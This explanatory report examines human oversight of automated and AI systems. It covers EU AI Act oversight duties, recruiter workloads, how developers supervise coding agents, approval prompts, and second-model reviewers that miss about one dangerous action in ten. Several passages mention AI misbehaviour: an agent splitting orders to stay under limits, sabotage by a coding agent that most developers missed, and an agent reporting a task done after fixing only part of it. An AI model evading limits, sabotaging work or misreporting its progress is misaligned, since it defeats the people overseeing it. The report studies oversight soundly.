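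FINRA also warns that an agent's reasoning can be hard to trace when it involves many steps. A supervisor might then take even longer to find a fault than Knight's staff did, which strengthens the case for stopping the system before looking for the fault. A limit on the value of orders works the same way whether a person, a fixed formula or an AI agent produced them. But an agent pursuing a badly chosen goal could split its orders to stay under a limit, as ESMA fears traders might, so firms need limits on the total as well as on each order.

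The EU's AI Act separately requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but this requirement does not currently cover AI-based algorithmic trading. ESMA notes that such trading is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, although the list is subject to review every year.

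## The human oversight duty in the EU AI Act

The AI Act leaves out algorithmic trading, but it covers many automated decisions about people, such as who gets a job interview or a loan. Its oversight duty applies only to "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in areas listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. AI can also be high-risk when it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that the EU safety laws listed in Annex I already regulate.

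The duty does not bind anyone yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Regulators and courts have therefore not had to decide what the duty requires in practice.

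Adding a human supervisor doesn't take an AI system out of the high-risk category. Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* gives the example of a tool that ranks job applications, which stays high-risk even if a manager approves the final hire.

### What the supervisor must be able to do

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. *Article 14* (European Commission, consolidated text of July 2026) requires the provider to supply the system in a way that lets its supervisors do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples in the table are invented.

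| Ability | Example for a recruiter whose system ranks applicants |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that it handles foreign qualifications badly; notice that nobody over 50 reached the shortlist |
| Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output ("automation bias") | Remember that a high score may be wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 92 is a rank or a probability |
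| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Interview someone it ranked 300th |
| Intervene, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure | Stop it before it sends rejections |

The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. According to In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, the Act's preamble adds that some systems should have built-in constraints they cannot override.

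The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk, they must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

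This is a rule about ability, like the duty of a British user-in-charge to be ready to take control, but it applies to companies rather than the supervisor. A recruiter who shops online while the system rejects applicants breaks neither article, though her employer might if it gave her too little training or support.

### What the Act leaves open

Neither article limits what else a supervisor may do while the system runs or how many systems one person may oversee, and neither sets a response time. Article 14 doesn't specify whether the supervisor must monitor constantly or may stand by for an alert. It requires a way to stop the system, but not an automatic fallback if nobody stops it.

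Article 26 also preserves the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" when the deployer carries out the provider's oversight measures. An employer could probably have one recruiter oversee ten systems while also conducting a full schedule of interviews, as long as the provider's instructions allowed it. A limit would most likely appear in those instructions, because deployers have to follow them. For example, a provider could specify that one person should review no more than 60 applications an hour. But customers buy the system to save staff time, so the provider has a commercial reason to leave such limits out.

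Official guidance has not yet filled the gap. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover which systems are high-risk. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that guidance on compliance is to follow. The Commission's plans for 2026 included guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

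A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), is more definite. For high-risk uses, it usually recommends that a person validate each action before it takes effect, even when there are many actions. It advises against having a person review the results only after the system has acted, because harm to someone's rights can be hard to reverse.

A draft European standard comes closest to addressing response times and workload. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft, has clauses headed "Reaction timeframe" and "Overload and conflict". The draft sorts oversight measures into continuous monitoring, alert-triggered intervention and retrospective review. Continuous monitoring matches the role of a Level 2 driver, and alert-triggered intervention matches that of a Level 3 driver. Retrospective review has no equivalent in a moving car, because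 reviewing a crash afterwards can't undo it.

A standard that covers every sector can hardly set a single response time in seconds, so the clause on reaction time more likely calls for providers to work out a time for each system. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* says the draft is intended mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. It would then affect a recruiter's employer mainly through the instructions that come with the system. DIN took comments on the draft until 7 October 2026, and the final version may differ.

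### Two people for each biometric match

The Act is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The word "separately" matters because a second reviewer who copies the first catches fewer mistakes. Suppose that each reviewer, working alone, would wrongly confirm 10 per cent of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 1 per cent. If the second reviewer accepts the first one's answer half the time, the figure rises to 5.5 per cent. Even reviewers who work separately will tend to be misled by the same resemblance, so 1 per cent is optimistic.

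*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), distinguishes two ways to organise such a check. In a sequential check, one person reviews the other's decision. In a parallel check, both judge at the same time without knowing the other's answer, which reduces the influence of one judgement on the other. Article 14 does not explicitly require the parallel form, but the draft standard has a clause on keeping reviewers independent.

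EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. These are some of the settings where a false match could do the most harm. When police use the technology to identify people from earlier recordings, they still may not make a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on its output.

### A recruiter with other work to do

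Suppose a company receives 400 job applications a day, and its AI system proposes 40 people for interview and 360 for rejection. The recruiter who supervises the system also conducts interviews and answers managers' questions, which leaves her an hour a day for oversight. If she checks every application, she has 9 seconds for each. At a more realistic 45 seconds each, checking them all, as AESIA recommends, would take five hours, and the company would lose much of the benefit of the system.

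She could instead spend half the hour on the shortlist and half on a random sample of 36 rejections, at 50 seconds each. If 18 of the 360 rejections are mistakes, her sample will include at least one of them about six days in seven, which gives her a chance to notice that something is wrong. But it will include fewer than two on average, so about 16 people will still lose their chance of an interview unless she stops the whole batch. The EDPS likewise objects that sampling can leave errors unnoticed for people whose cases nobody selects.

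The timing of the rejections matters as much as the size of the sample. If the system emails applicants as soon as it has ranked them, the recruiter can only try to correct mistakes afterwards. If it holds the emails until she releases them, applicants may wait longer for news while she conducts a long interview, but the delay does them little other harm. Because nothing goes out without her, the company can let her do other work.

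Article 26 expressly requires the company to keep logs and inform applicants. For its other duties, the company needs records good enough to convince an inspector. According to an article published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, deployers will have to show how they use and monitor each system and how they escalate problems. The table lists what the company could record.

| Subject | Source of the requirement | Possible entry |
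|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's competence, training and authority | Article 26 | Trained on the system's known errors; may override any ranking or stop all rejections without asking a manager |
| Monitoring | Article 26 and the provider's instructions | Reads the shortlist and 36 random rejections each day |
| Suspension | Article 26 | Suspends the system if the sample suggests discrimination; tells the provider and the authority |
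| Logs | Article 26 | Keeps them for at least six months |
| Notice to applicants | Article 26 | States in each job advertisement that AI helps to rank applications |
| Degree of autonomy | AESIA's guide (not binding) | System proposes rejections; recruiter releases them |
| Other work | No explicit rule | No calls or interviews from 9 to 10 a.m. |
| Number of systems | No explicit rule | This one only |
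| Response time and fallback | No explicit rule | Answers alerts the same day; rejections wait until then |

The last three entries largely determine whether the recruiter can do her job, but the company could omit them without clearly breaching either article. An inspector might still argue that an hour a day is not "necessary support".

### Whether people can do what the duty assumes

Critics of oversight duties argue that lawmakers assume supervisors have abilities that people often lack. The EDPS report collects evidence for this. In one experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, regardless of experience. In another, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, and they did worse when the system gave a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation. These findings are a problem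 for the Act because it relies on supervisors to interpret output correctly.

In a third study, the Commission's research centre tested 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. They were no more likely to follow an AI system designed to be fair than one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. This suggests a problem with motives as well as ability. A recruiter may notice the bias but not correct it because she thinks her manager wants quick hires.

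Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm in Poland's job centres sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

Article 26 addresses much of what went wrong in Poland, since a deployer that forbids overrides has not given its staff the authority the article requires. The mammogram problem is harder to fix by law. Article 14 requires only that supervisors be able to remain aware of automation bias, and knowing about a bias may not be enough to resist it. The EDPS cites research in which experiencing system failures during training reduced the bias, so practice with such failures looks more promising than a warning.

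AESIA recommends practice of this kind, in which the system deliberately produces errors and the deployer records whether staff catch them. It would allow this only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could cause a real one. In airport security, by contrast, software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images during ordinary work and tells screeners whether they noticed. A company could safely do the same in recruitment with an invented applicant. This would also show whether a recruiter with other work to do is still paying attention. Her rate of agreement with the system cannot show this, because she might agree 95 per cent of the time either because the system is usually right or because she has stopped reading.

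*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares two ways regulators can test human oversight. Checklists are cheap but may not reveal whether oversight works, while experiments on real supervisors cost more. The paper also mentions that the rules don't specify the maximum length of an oversight shift.

Defenders of a flexible duty can reply that no single limit would suit all these systems. A doctor who checks an insulin pump's proposed dose must decide before the patient needs the dose, while an official who checks a proposed welfare payment may have days. Despite its criticism, the EDPS also concludes that there is no "one-size-fits-all model" for human oversight.

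That is a good argument against setting one number for everybody, but a weaker one against making each provider state a response time and a maximum workload for its own system and show with tests that supervisors can manage them. The Law Commissions wanted British car companies to justify their own time budgets in much the same way. The EU could ask for this in its guidelines or final standard without amending the Act.

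### When a coding agent falls outside the duty

A coding agent that writes ordinary business software falls outside Articles 14 and 26, because programming is not on the list of high-risk uses. This is true even if the agent can do serious damage, such as by deleting a customer database. The classification depends mainly on what the provider intends the system for, not on how much it can do unsupervised.

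Some agents could still come under the duty. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines mean that a general-purpose system can count as high-risk if its provider does not consistently exclude high-risk uses in its instructions, technical documentation and advertising. An agent could therefore count as high-risk if its provider advertises it for sorting job applications as well as for programming, or sells it to control safety equipment at a waterworks. If a developer uses an ordinary agent to write a recruitment system, the finished system is high-risk, but writing it does not make the agent high-risk.

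Two exclusions in the amended Act, reproduced by Osborne Clarke (2026), have limited effect on the oversight duty. People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes have no deployer duties, which covers a hobbyist at home but not an employee. The exclusion for free and open-source systems does not apply to high-risk ones. For most professional programming, the Act's oversight duty therefore leaves employers and the makers of coding agents to decide whether a developer may step away while the agent works.

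## What developers do while coding agents work

Unless their employer has a rule, developers usually decide how closely to watch a coding agent. A developer starts an agent by describing a task, such as adding a payment page to a website. The agent reads the relevant files, edits them, runs commands and tests, and edits again based on the results. It continues until it finishes or stops to ask a question, or until the developer interrupts it. Meanwhile, she may follow its output on the screen, answer email, start a second agent or go home.

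Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, takes about 45 seconds. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it next stops. The longest one in a thousand turns lasted more than about 25 minutes in October 2025 and over 45 minutes by January 2026. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default on most plans to a mode that needs fewer approvals. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, this makes it more practical to leave the agent running for hours.

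### Oversight before, during and after a run

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes how 17 developers supervised their agents. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, interviewed each developer for about an hour in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents every day, 13 had at least seven years' programming experience, and 12 were Microsoft employees. The interviewer asked what the developers did before, during and after a run, which is partly why the findings follow that order.

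| Oversight work | What developers do | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | Write standing instructions; forbid certain actions or code libraries | Agents don't always follow instructions; developers know little about how agents work or what happens to their data |
| Planning with the agent | Correct the agent's draft plan; split up the task; write key pieces of code themselves | It is hard to know how much detail the agent needs, and to put it into words |
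| Monitoring during the run | Glance at logs and at the agent's stated reasoning; pause or stop the agent | The stated reasoning can be wrong; correcting an agent partway through often fails |
| Review afterwards | Compare the old and new code; run tests; ask another AI system to check | Developers don't know code they didn't write; every fix may require another full review |

Developers did much of their supervision before the agent started. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another had learned not to leave all the decisions to the agent, because it would make an important technical choice, forget it hours later and choose something else. Many split a large task into pieces they could test separately. A developer who gives the agent a small, well-defined task has less to understand when she comes back. A driver can't simplify the traffic in this way before she turns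 her attention to something else.

The developers rarely watched an agent work, and most never deliberately looked at its reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest the tasks were too small to need watching. One developer said a task on production software typically took the agent "a few dozen seconds to a minute". Two others mentioned runs of 15 to 25 minutes, one of them for prototypes. Some noticed trouble only from indirect signs, such as a run that went on too long. One developer found that an agent seldom recovered after a correction, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the instruction and start again.

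The developers talked most about checking the finished work. One approved every line, because colleagues relied on him to know exactly what the code did. Another let the agent "run wild" on demonstrations whose design didn't matter. Others used rules of thumb, of which the study identifies four:

- **The plan shows what the agent did.** Developers check the plan and skip some of the code. This fails if the agent departed from the plan.
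- **Code that passes its tests is correct.** This is only as reliable as the tests, and the agent may have written those too.
- **A quick look will reveal problems.** Developers skim the code, the agent's explanation or its summary of changes.
- **It is reasonable to trust the agent on unfamiliar ground.** One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier.

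Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these rules as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That is fair, since reading everything would use up much of the time the agent saves. But skimming is a weak check. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94 per cent failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. The rule about unfamiliar ground is the most worrying, because it leads developers to do the least checking in the areas they know least about. One developer gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

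Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common these habits are. The interviews also took place when the developers mostly delegated small tasks. A developer who leaves an agent alone for two hours may have given it a task large enough to go badly wrong.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's usage data cover far more people but contain less detail about what they were doing. The table compares new and experienced users of Claude Code.

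| Measure | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needs no manual approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions so far) | Over 40% (about 750 sessions so far) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (about 10 sessions so far) | About 9% |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise differently rather than less. New users approve each action in advance and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The figures fit that explanation, but they don't measure how closely anyone was watching. A user who came back from lunch, saw that the agent had misunderstood and stopped it would count as having interrupted, though she had watched none of the work. In the 91 per cent of turns without an interruption, the user might have followed every step or been out of the room.

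Users also interrupt for different reasons. In 32 per cent of the interruptions in Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical information or a correction. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent, the user already had enough help to continue alone. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who stop after ten, so the table doesn't necessarily show individuals changing their habits.

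Part of the rise in automatic approval may simply reflect users changing a setting, since manual approval was the default at the time. The default changed in August 2026, so the 20 per cent figure probably no longer describes new users. Anthropic also reports that people use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week, so they may gain experience quickly.

The agent can also stop on its own to ask the developer a question, which is the closest equivalent to a car's takeover request. Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops), while 11 per cent of stops were to ask for approval. Anthropic warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments. A developer who only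 waits for questions is standing by, but she is still responsible for mistakes the agent never asks about. Unlike a driver, she can often look for those mistakes after the run.

### Waiting for one agent

Some developers do try to watch. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 engineers, designers and researchers who use agents daily. Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, and one had stopped a run after noticing the agent was in the wrong folder. But most found its running commentary hard to follow and felt they were wasting time. Eleven also switched to other work, and seven used their phones or social media. They couldn't plan around the wait because a task might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". One participant regularly missed the end of a run despite watching for it.

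Pu and colleagues then observed 16 people, half of them building small web tools and half making videos with AI. With the ordinary software, the median wait was 76 seconds. People left the agent's browser tab in 26 of 56 waits and spent 35 per cent of their waiting time in other tabs. One person reported texting a partner, shopping for a gift and reading email while waiting. The logs undercount side activities because they didn't capture phone use while the agent stayed on the screen.

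The researchers also tried a side panel where people could ask about the agent's work and see decisions it had made without instructions. Time in other tabs fell to 13 per cent. Participants felt more involved in the work but also reported more mental effort. The panel shows that a side activity can help with supervision, unlike reading a magazine in a car. It might suit waits of a minute or two better than runs of several hours, when people will want to do something else.

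### Supervising several agents at once

Many developers fill the wait by starting another agent. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 researchers and developers who regularly do this. The interviewees estimated that they spent 45 per cent of their coding time running several AI sessions at once, 49 per cent running one, and 6 per cent working without AI. Eight of the 14 usually ran three sessions. The most each had run at once was generally between three and eight, although one described handing small tasks to 20 sessions in the cloud.

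Runs can also be long. One developer in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) works on three to eight projects at a time. While writing about this, the developer had agents reorganising the code of four projects, and each run would take one to two hours.

A developer running several agents supervises the others while one works. She is more like someone looking after several cars from a control room than a driver who looks up from a magazine, because turning to one agent means she stops watching the others. The people Long and colleagues interviewed missed errors and requests for clarification because they were absorbed in another session. Some came back to find that an agent had been waiting for an answer.

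A simple calculation shows what limits the number of agents. Suppose each agent works for *R* minutes and then needs the developer for *S* minutes. In one cycle of *R* + *S* minutes, she can attend to

*N* = (*R* + *S*)/*S* = 1 + *R*/*S*

agents without keeping any waiting. If *R* is 10 and *S* is 4, *N* is 3.5, so she can manage three. If she needs two extra minutes each time to remember what the agent was doing, *S* becomes 6 and *N* falls to 2.7, so a third agent will sometimes have to wait. These figures are invented, and real agents don't stop at such regular intervals. But they show how a fairly small switching cost can use up the benefit of another agent. They also show how she can appear to manage more agents simply by checking each one less carefully.

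Developers have found ways to limit the extra work of managing several agents. Eleven of the 14 divided tasks so that agents wouldn't change the same parts of the code, and seven kept written logs of decisions and results. One developer had let agents' work overlap, and reconciling their changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have.

Long and colleagues built a dashboard that plans tasks, summarises each agent's work and flags agents that need attention. They tested it on 16 people, each of whom did one 20-minute session with the dashboard and one without.

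| Measure | Without dashboard | With dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Felt that interventions redirected the agent (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The last two differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The dashboard helped people notice that an agent needed them, but there is no good evidence that it helped them decide what to do next. Some participants said that keeping track by hand had forced them to remember what each agent was doing. For one, using the dashboard felt like "giving up my internal representation". The task also left out code review, where a poor understanding of the work would probably have done the most damage.

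### Reconstructing the agent's work

A developer who returns to an agent's work needs to know its history: what she asked for, what the agent changed and why, and which approaches it has already tried. A driver who takes over from an automated car mostly needs to know what is around her now, which she can see through the windows and in the mirrors. *Omo* (Hapuarachchi and Edwards, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an agent to preserve a worksheet's line breaks in both the preview and the exported PDF, then goes to a meeting. An hour later the agent reports that it is done, but it has fixed only the preview, and she will notice only if she remembers that she asked for both.

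The history can be very long. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, while an average adult reads about 5.3. A developer would need six to nine hours to read everything an agent wrote in an hour without pausing. Agents spend part of a run waiting for tests and other programs, and the developer doesn't need to read every word. But she has to decide what to skip, usually with the help of a summary written by the agent she is checking.

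Hapuarachchi and Edwards cite a 2009 study of 10,000 programming sessions, in which programmers resuming their own work rarely started editing within a minute and usually looked through the code first. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites recovery times of 10 to 15 minutes after interruptions to bug fixing and 30 to 60 minutes for work on a system's architecture or security. These figures may not apply when an agent does the work. A developer who glances at her email for 76 seconds probably won't lose ten minutes, and one who returns after two hours will find that the agent has changed the code.

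*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured how well people understand code they didn't write. Each of 35 students, academics and professional developers wrote one short piece of code alone and another with an AI chat program. For a third task, they only read the description. The researchers then planted errors in the participants' own code and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked them to find the errors.

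| Code | Average time to write it | Errors found | Estimated time per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 24 min 41 s | 88.5% | 32.5 s |
| Written with AI | 14 min 31 s | 80.0% | 41.6 s |
| Never seen before | – | 66.9% | 87.2 s |

The AI saved people about ten minutes of writing, and they spent only 30 seconds longer in total searching for errors. They also missed more of the errors, but for small programs the time saved seems worth it. However, the participants had chatted with the AI, tested the result themselves, and looked for errors in the same session. Someone who left an agent alone all afternoon may be closer to the last row, with far more code to search.

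Using an agent seems to weaken people's understanding of their own code even when they are present while it works. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) studied 54 computer science students building a simple web game. Half used an agent that edited their files. The other half used a chatbot that gave only general help, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent users produced better games in less time but scored much lower on questions about their own code, by more than 0.8 standard deviations.

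The way students reviewed the agent's edits may also have affected their scores. Students who at some point let edits through without reviewing them answered 62 per cent of the questions correctly, and those who accepted changes file by file answered 78 per cent correctly. However, the groups had only six and seven members, and the careful reviewers already knew more about web programming. Even the careful reviewers scored below the average chatbot user, so reviewing an agent's work carefully may not replace the understanding that comes from writing it.

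Developers' poor understanding of a system can stay hidden for a long time. Practitioners quoted in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) describe losing their understanding of a system while its tests continued to pass. A code review reveals the problem only if the reviewer asks about the reasoning behind the code as well as what it does. Some teams stop trying to understand the code. A developer in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said that "people cannot understand the code, so we let AI inspect it". The AI may well fix a bug this way, but the developer is no better prepared to step in if it gets the repair wrong.

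### No equivalent of takeover time

Researchers have timed thousands of takeovers by drivers of automated cars, but nobody seems to have made comparable measurements for coding agents. The experiment on planted errors comes closest because it timed how quickly people found a fault. However, its participants used a chat program and didn't have to notice a request or return from another activity.

Computer logs don't show what developers do while agents work. *Idleness is Relative* (2026) analyses the pauses between an agent's steps in order to use computer memory more efficiently. Long pauses account for 99 per cent of the total, but they include slow tests and waits for other agents as well as waits for people. Even if the logs separated out the waits for people, they wouldn't show whether a developer who answered after 20 minutes had spent most of that time reading the code or at lunch.

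The end of a takeover is also harder to identify. In a car, researchers can stop timing when the driver turns the wheel. A developer can click "allow" within a second without understanding what they approved, so a fast response might be a bad sign. Hapuarachchi and Edwards have proposed a better test but haven't run it yet. Participants would leave several projects and return to them after a short break and again the next day. A return would count as correct only if the person could state the original goal, explain what had changed and give the agent a suitable next instruction.

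Timing each part of that test would distinguish a developer who doesn't notice the agent's question from one who notices at once but takes half an hour to understand it. A louder alert might help the first developer, but the second needs smaller tasks or better records. An employer could also use the results, rather than a developer's own estimate, to decide how many agents she should supervise.

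A developer who is slow to return to an agent that has stopped usually loses only time. If the agent is still running, it may build another hour's work on a mistake she hasn't noticed, and she will have more to reconstruct when she looks.

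## Approval prompts and unattended runs of coding agents

When a coding agent needs permission for an action, it shows an approval prompt and waits for a person to allow or refuse it. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) treats these pauses as one of the four basic parts of software built from agents, along with the agents, their tools and their data. An approval prompt works like a takeover request, except that it has no deadline, so a developer can answer it the next morning.

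Waiting for approval can delay work by hours, though. Luo and Leon-Garcia mention a 25-hour run by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If an agent on such a run stops at 6 p.m. to ask whether it may download a harmless package, and the developer comes back at 9 a.m., the run is delayed by 15 hours. The developer therefore has a good reason to allow more actions in advance.

Approval prompts can fail because the agent does harm through an action that triggers no prompt, or because it shows so many prompts that the developer stops reading them. Fixing either problem tends to make the other worse, because an agent that asks before more kinds of action also interrupts more often.

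### What Claude Code and Codex ask about

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six settings for Claude Code, which differ mainly in the kinds of action that need approval. Codex relies more on a sandbox, a set of limits on which files and networks the agent's commands can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, one setting defines those limits and another determines when Codex must ask to go beyond them. The table gives the main choices as of May 2026 for Codex and late 2026 for Claude Code. The last column is an inference from how each setting works.

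| Setting | What the agent does without asking | Where the developer can be |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: manual | Reads files | Close by, since most edits and commands wait for her |
| Claude Code: accept edits | Also edits, moves and deletes files in the project folder | Away for short periods, if she reviews the changes later |
| Claude Code: auto | Nearly everything, with a second model checking riskier actions | Away, but reachable |
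| Claude Code: don't ask | Only what she has approved in advance; it refuses the rest | Anywhere |
| Claude Code: bypass permissions | Almost everything, unchecked | Anywhere, if the agent runs on an isolated machine |
| Codex: read-only | Reads files | Close by |
| Codex: auto preset | Edits files and runs commands in the project folder, with no network access | Away until the agent needs something outside the folder |
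| Codex: auto-review | The same, with a second agent deciding most requests to go further | Away, but reachable |
| Codex: full access | Everything, with no sandbox | Anywhere, though OpenAI advises against this setting |

Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which the agent explores the project and proposes changes for approval before it edits anything. In Codex, a developer can turn off approval prompts but keep the sandbox, so the agent works within the sandbox's limits and never asks to exceed them.

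As with cars, the supervisor's role depends on the setting, not the product. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) sorts the use of coding agents into six levels by what a person still approves. The same agent can work at Level 3, where a person supervises the session and approves individual commands or risky steps, or at Level 4, where a person approves only the finished result. At Level 4, a mistake can therefore reach shared systems before anyone checks it.

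The starting mode can depend on the developer's subscription plan. Claude Code starts in auto mode on the Pro, Max and Team plans but in manual mode on Enterprise plans, so a freelancer may get far fewer prompts than an employee of a large company who uses the same program.

The two agents also respond differently when the second model keeps refusing actions. In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to prompting the developer after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total. If it is running from a script and cannot show prompts, it skips the blocked action and continues the task. Codex ends its current turn after 3 refusals in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. Stopping seems safer when later steps depend on earlier ones. An agent that cannot back up a database, for example, should not go on to change it.

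A developer who plans to leave the agent running unattended should put her limits in the settings. If she types "wait until I review before deploying", Claude Code's second model will block a deployment, but the instruction can disappear when the program shortens a long conversation to save space. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which blocks the action in every mode. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep going instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions, so she can expect fewer chances to correct a misunderstanding.

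### Whether people read the prompts

Anthropic reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The approval rate alone doesn't prove inattention, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent if only 3 per cent deserved refusal. However, the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents. They may simply dislike some of those plans, but they must be reading many of them.

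Anthropic tested more directly whether people read approval prompts by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The share was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so these figures compare different people rather than tracking the same people as they tired.

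The testers had no project of their own at risk, so they might have read less carefully than a developer protecting her own customers' data. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Even if developers at work caught three times as many of the dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

Many people avoid the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. Others write rules that allow a whole class of commands. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python". Such a rule permits almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send data over the internet.

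### A second model as reviewer

Anthropic gave the testers' 1,053 dangerous commands to the model that reviews actions in auto mode, and the model blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. Its performance did not decline in longer sessions. The testers caught six commands that the model had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6 per cent.

Trębacz and colleagues give figures for a similar system in Codex, which reviews only requests to go beyond the sandbox. They illustrate its use inside OpenAI with a snapshot of 10,000 actions:

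| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer, which approved them | 713 |
| Refused, after which the agent found a safer way to continue | 4 |
| Refused, after which the agent stopped and asked the user | 3 |

The agent would have interrupted the user 720 times with manual approval, or about once every 14 actions, but it did so only 3 times with automatic review, or about once every 3,300. When interruptions are that rare, a developer can leave for hours, and the prompts she does get are more likely to need her attention.

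The Codex reviewer refused the action in 90.3 per cent of artificial test cases where the agent went further than its user wanted, for example by doing something irreversible. Both companies' reviewers therefore missed about one dangerous action in ten in these tests. If an agent proposed seven dangerous commands over several months, and a reviewer had an independent 89 per cent chance of catching each one, the chance that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.89⁷, or about 56 per cent.

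OpenAI also warns that its reviewer evaluates only requests to cross the sandbox boundary. It never examined the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox, so the harm they could do depends on what the sandbox contains. An agent could overwrite a week's work in the project folder without any review. Anthropic still advises developers to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems (the live systems that customers use).

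### A model of a tiring reviewer

If each prompt makes a person less likely to read the next one, more prompts could mean less safety. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation. A guard, consisting of fixed rules and an AI model, gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold run immediately, and the rest go to a person. On the ℓth review, the chance that this person catches a dangerous action is

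*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

where *C* is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. The formula assumes a perfect reviewer for the first *C* reviews. Each further review then lowers the chance by two percentage points until it reaches 20 per cent, where it stays. If *C* is 25, the reviewer has an 80 per cent chance of catching a dangerous action on the 35th review and a 30 per cent chance on the 60th.

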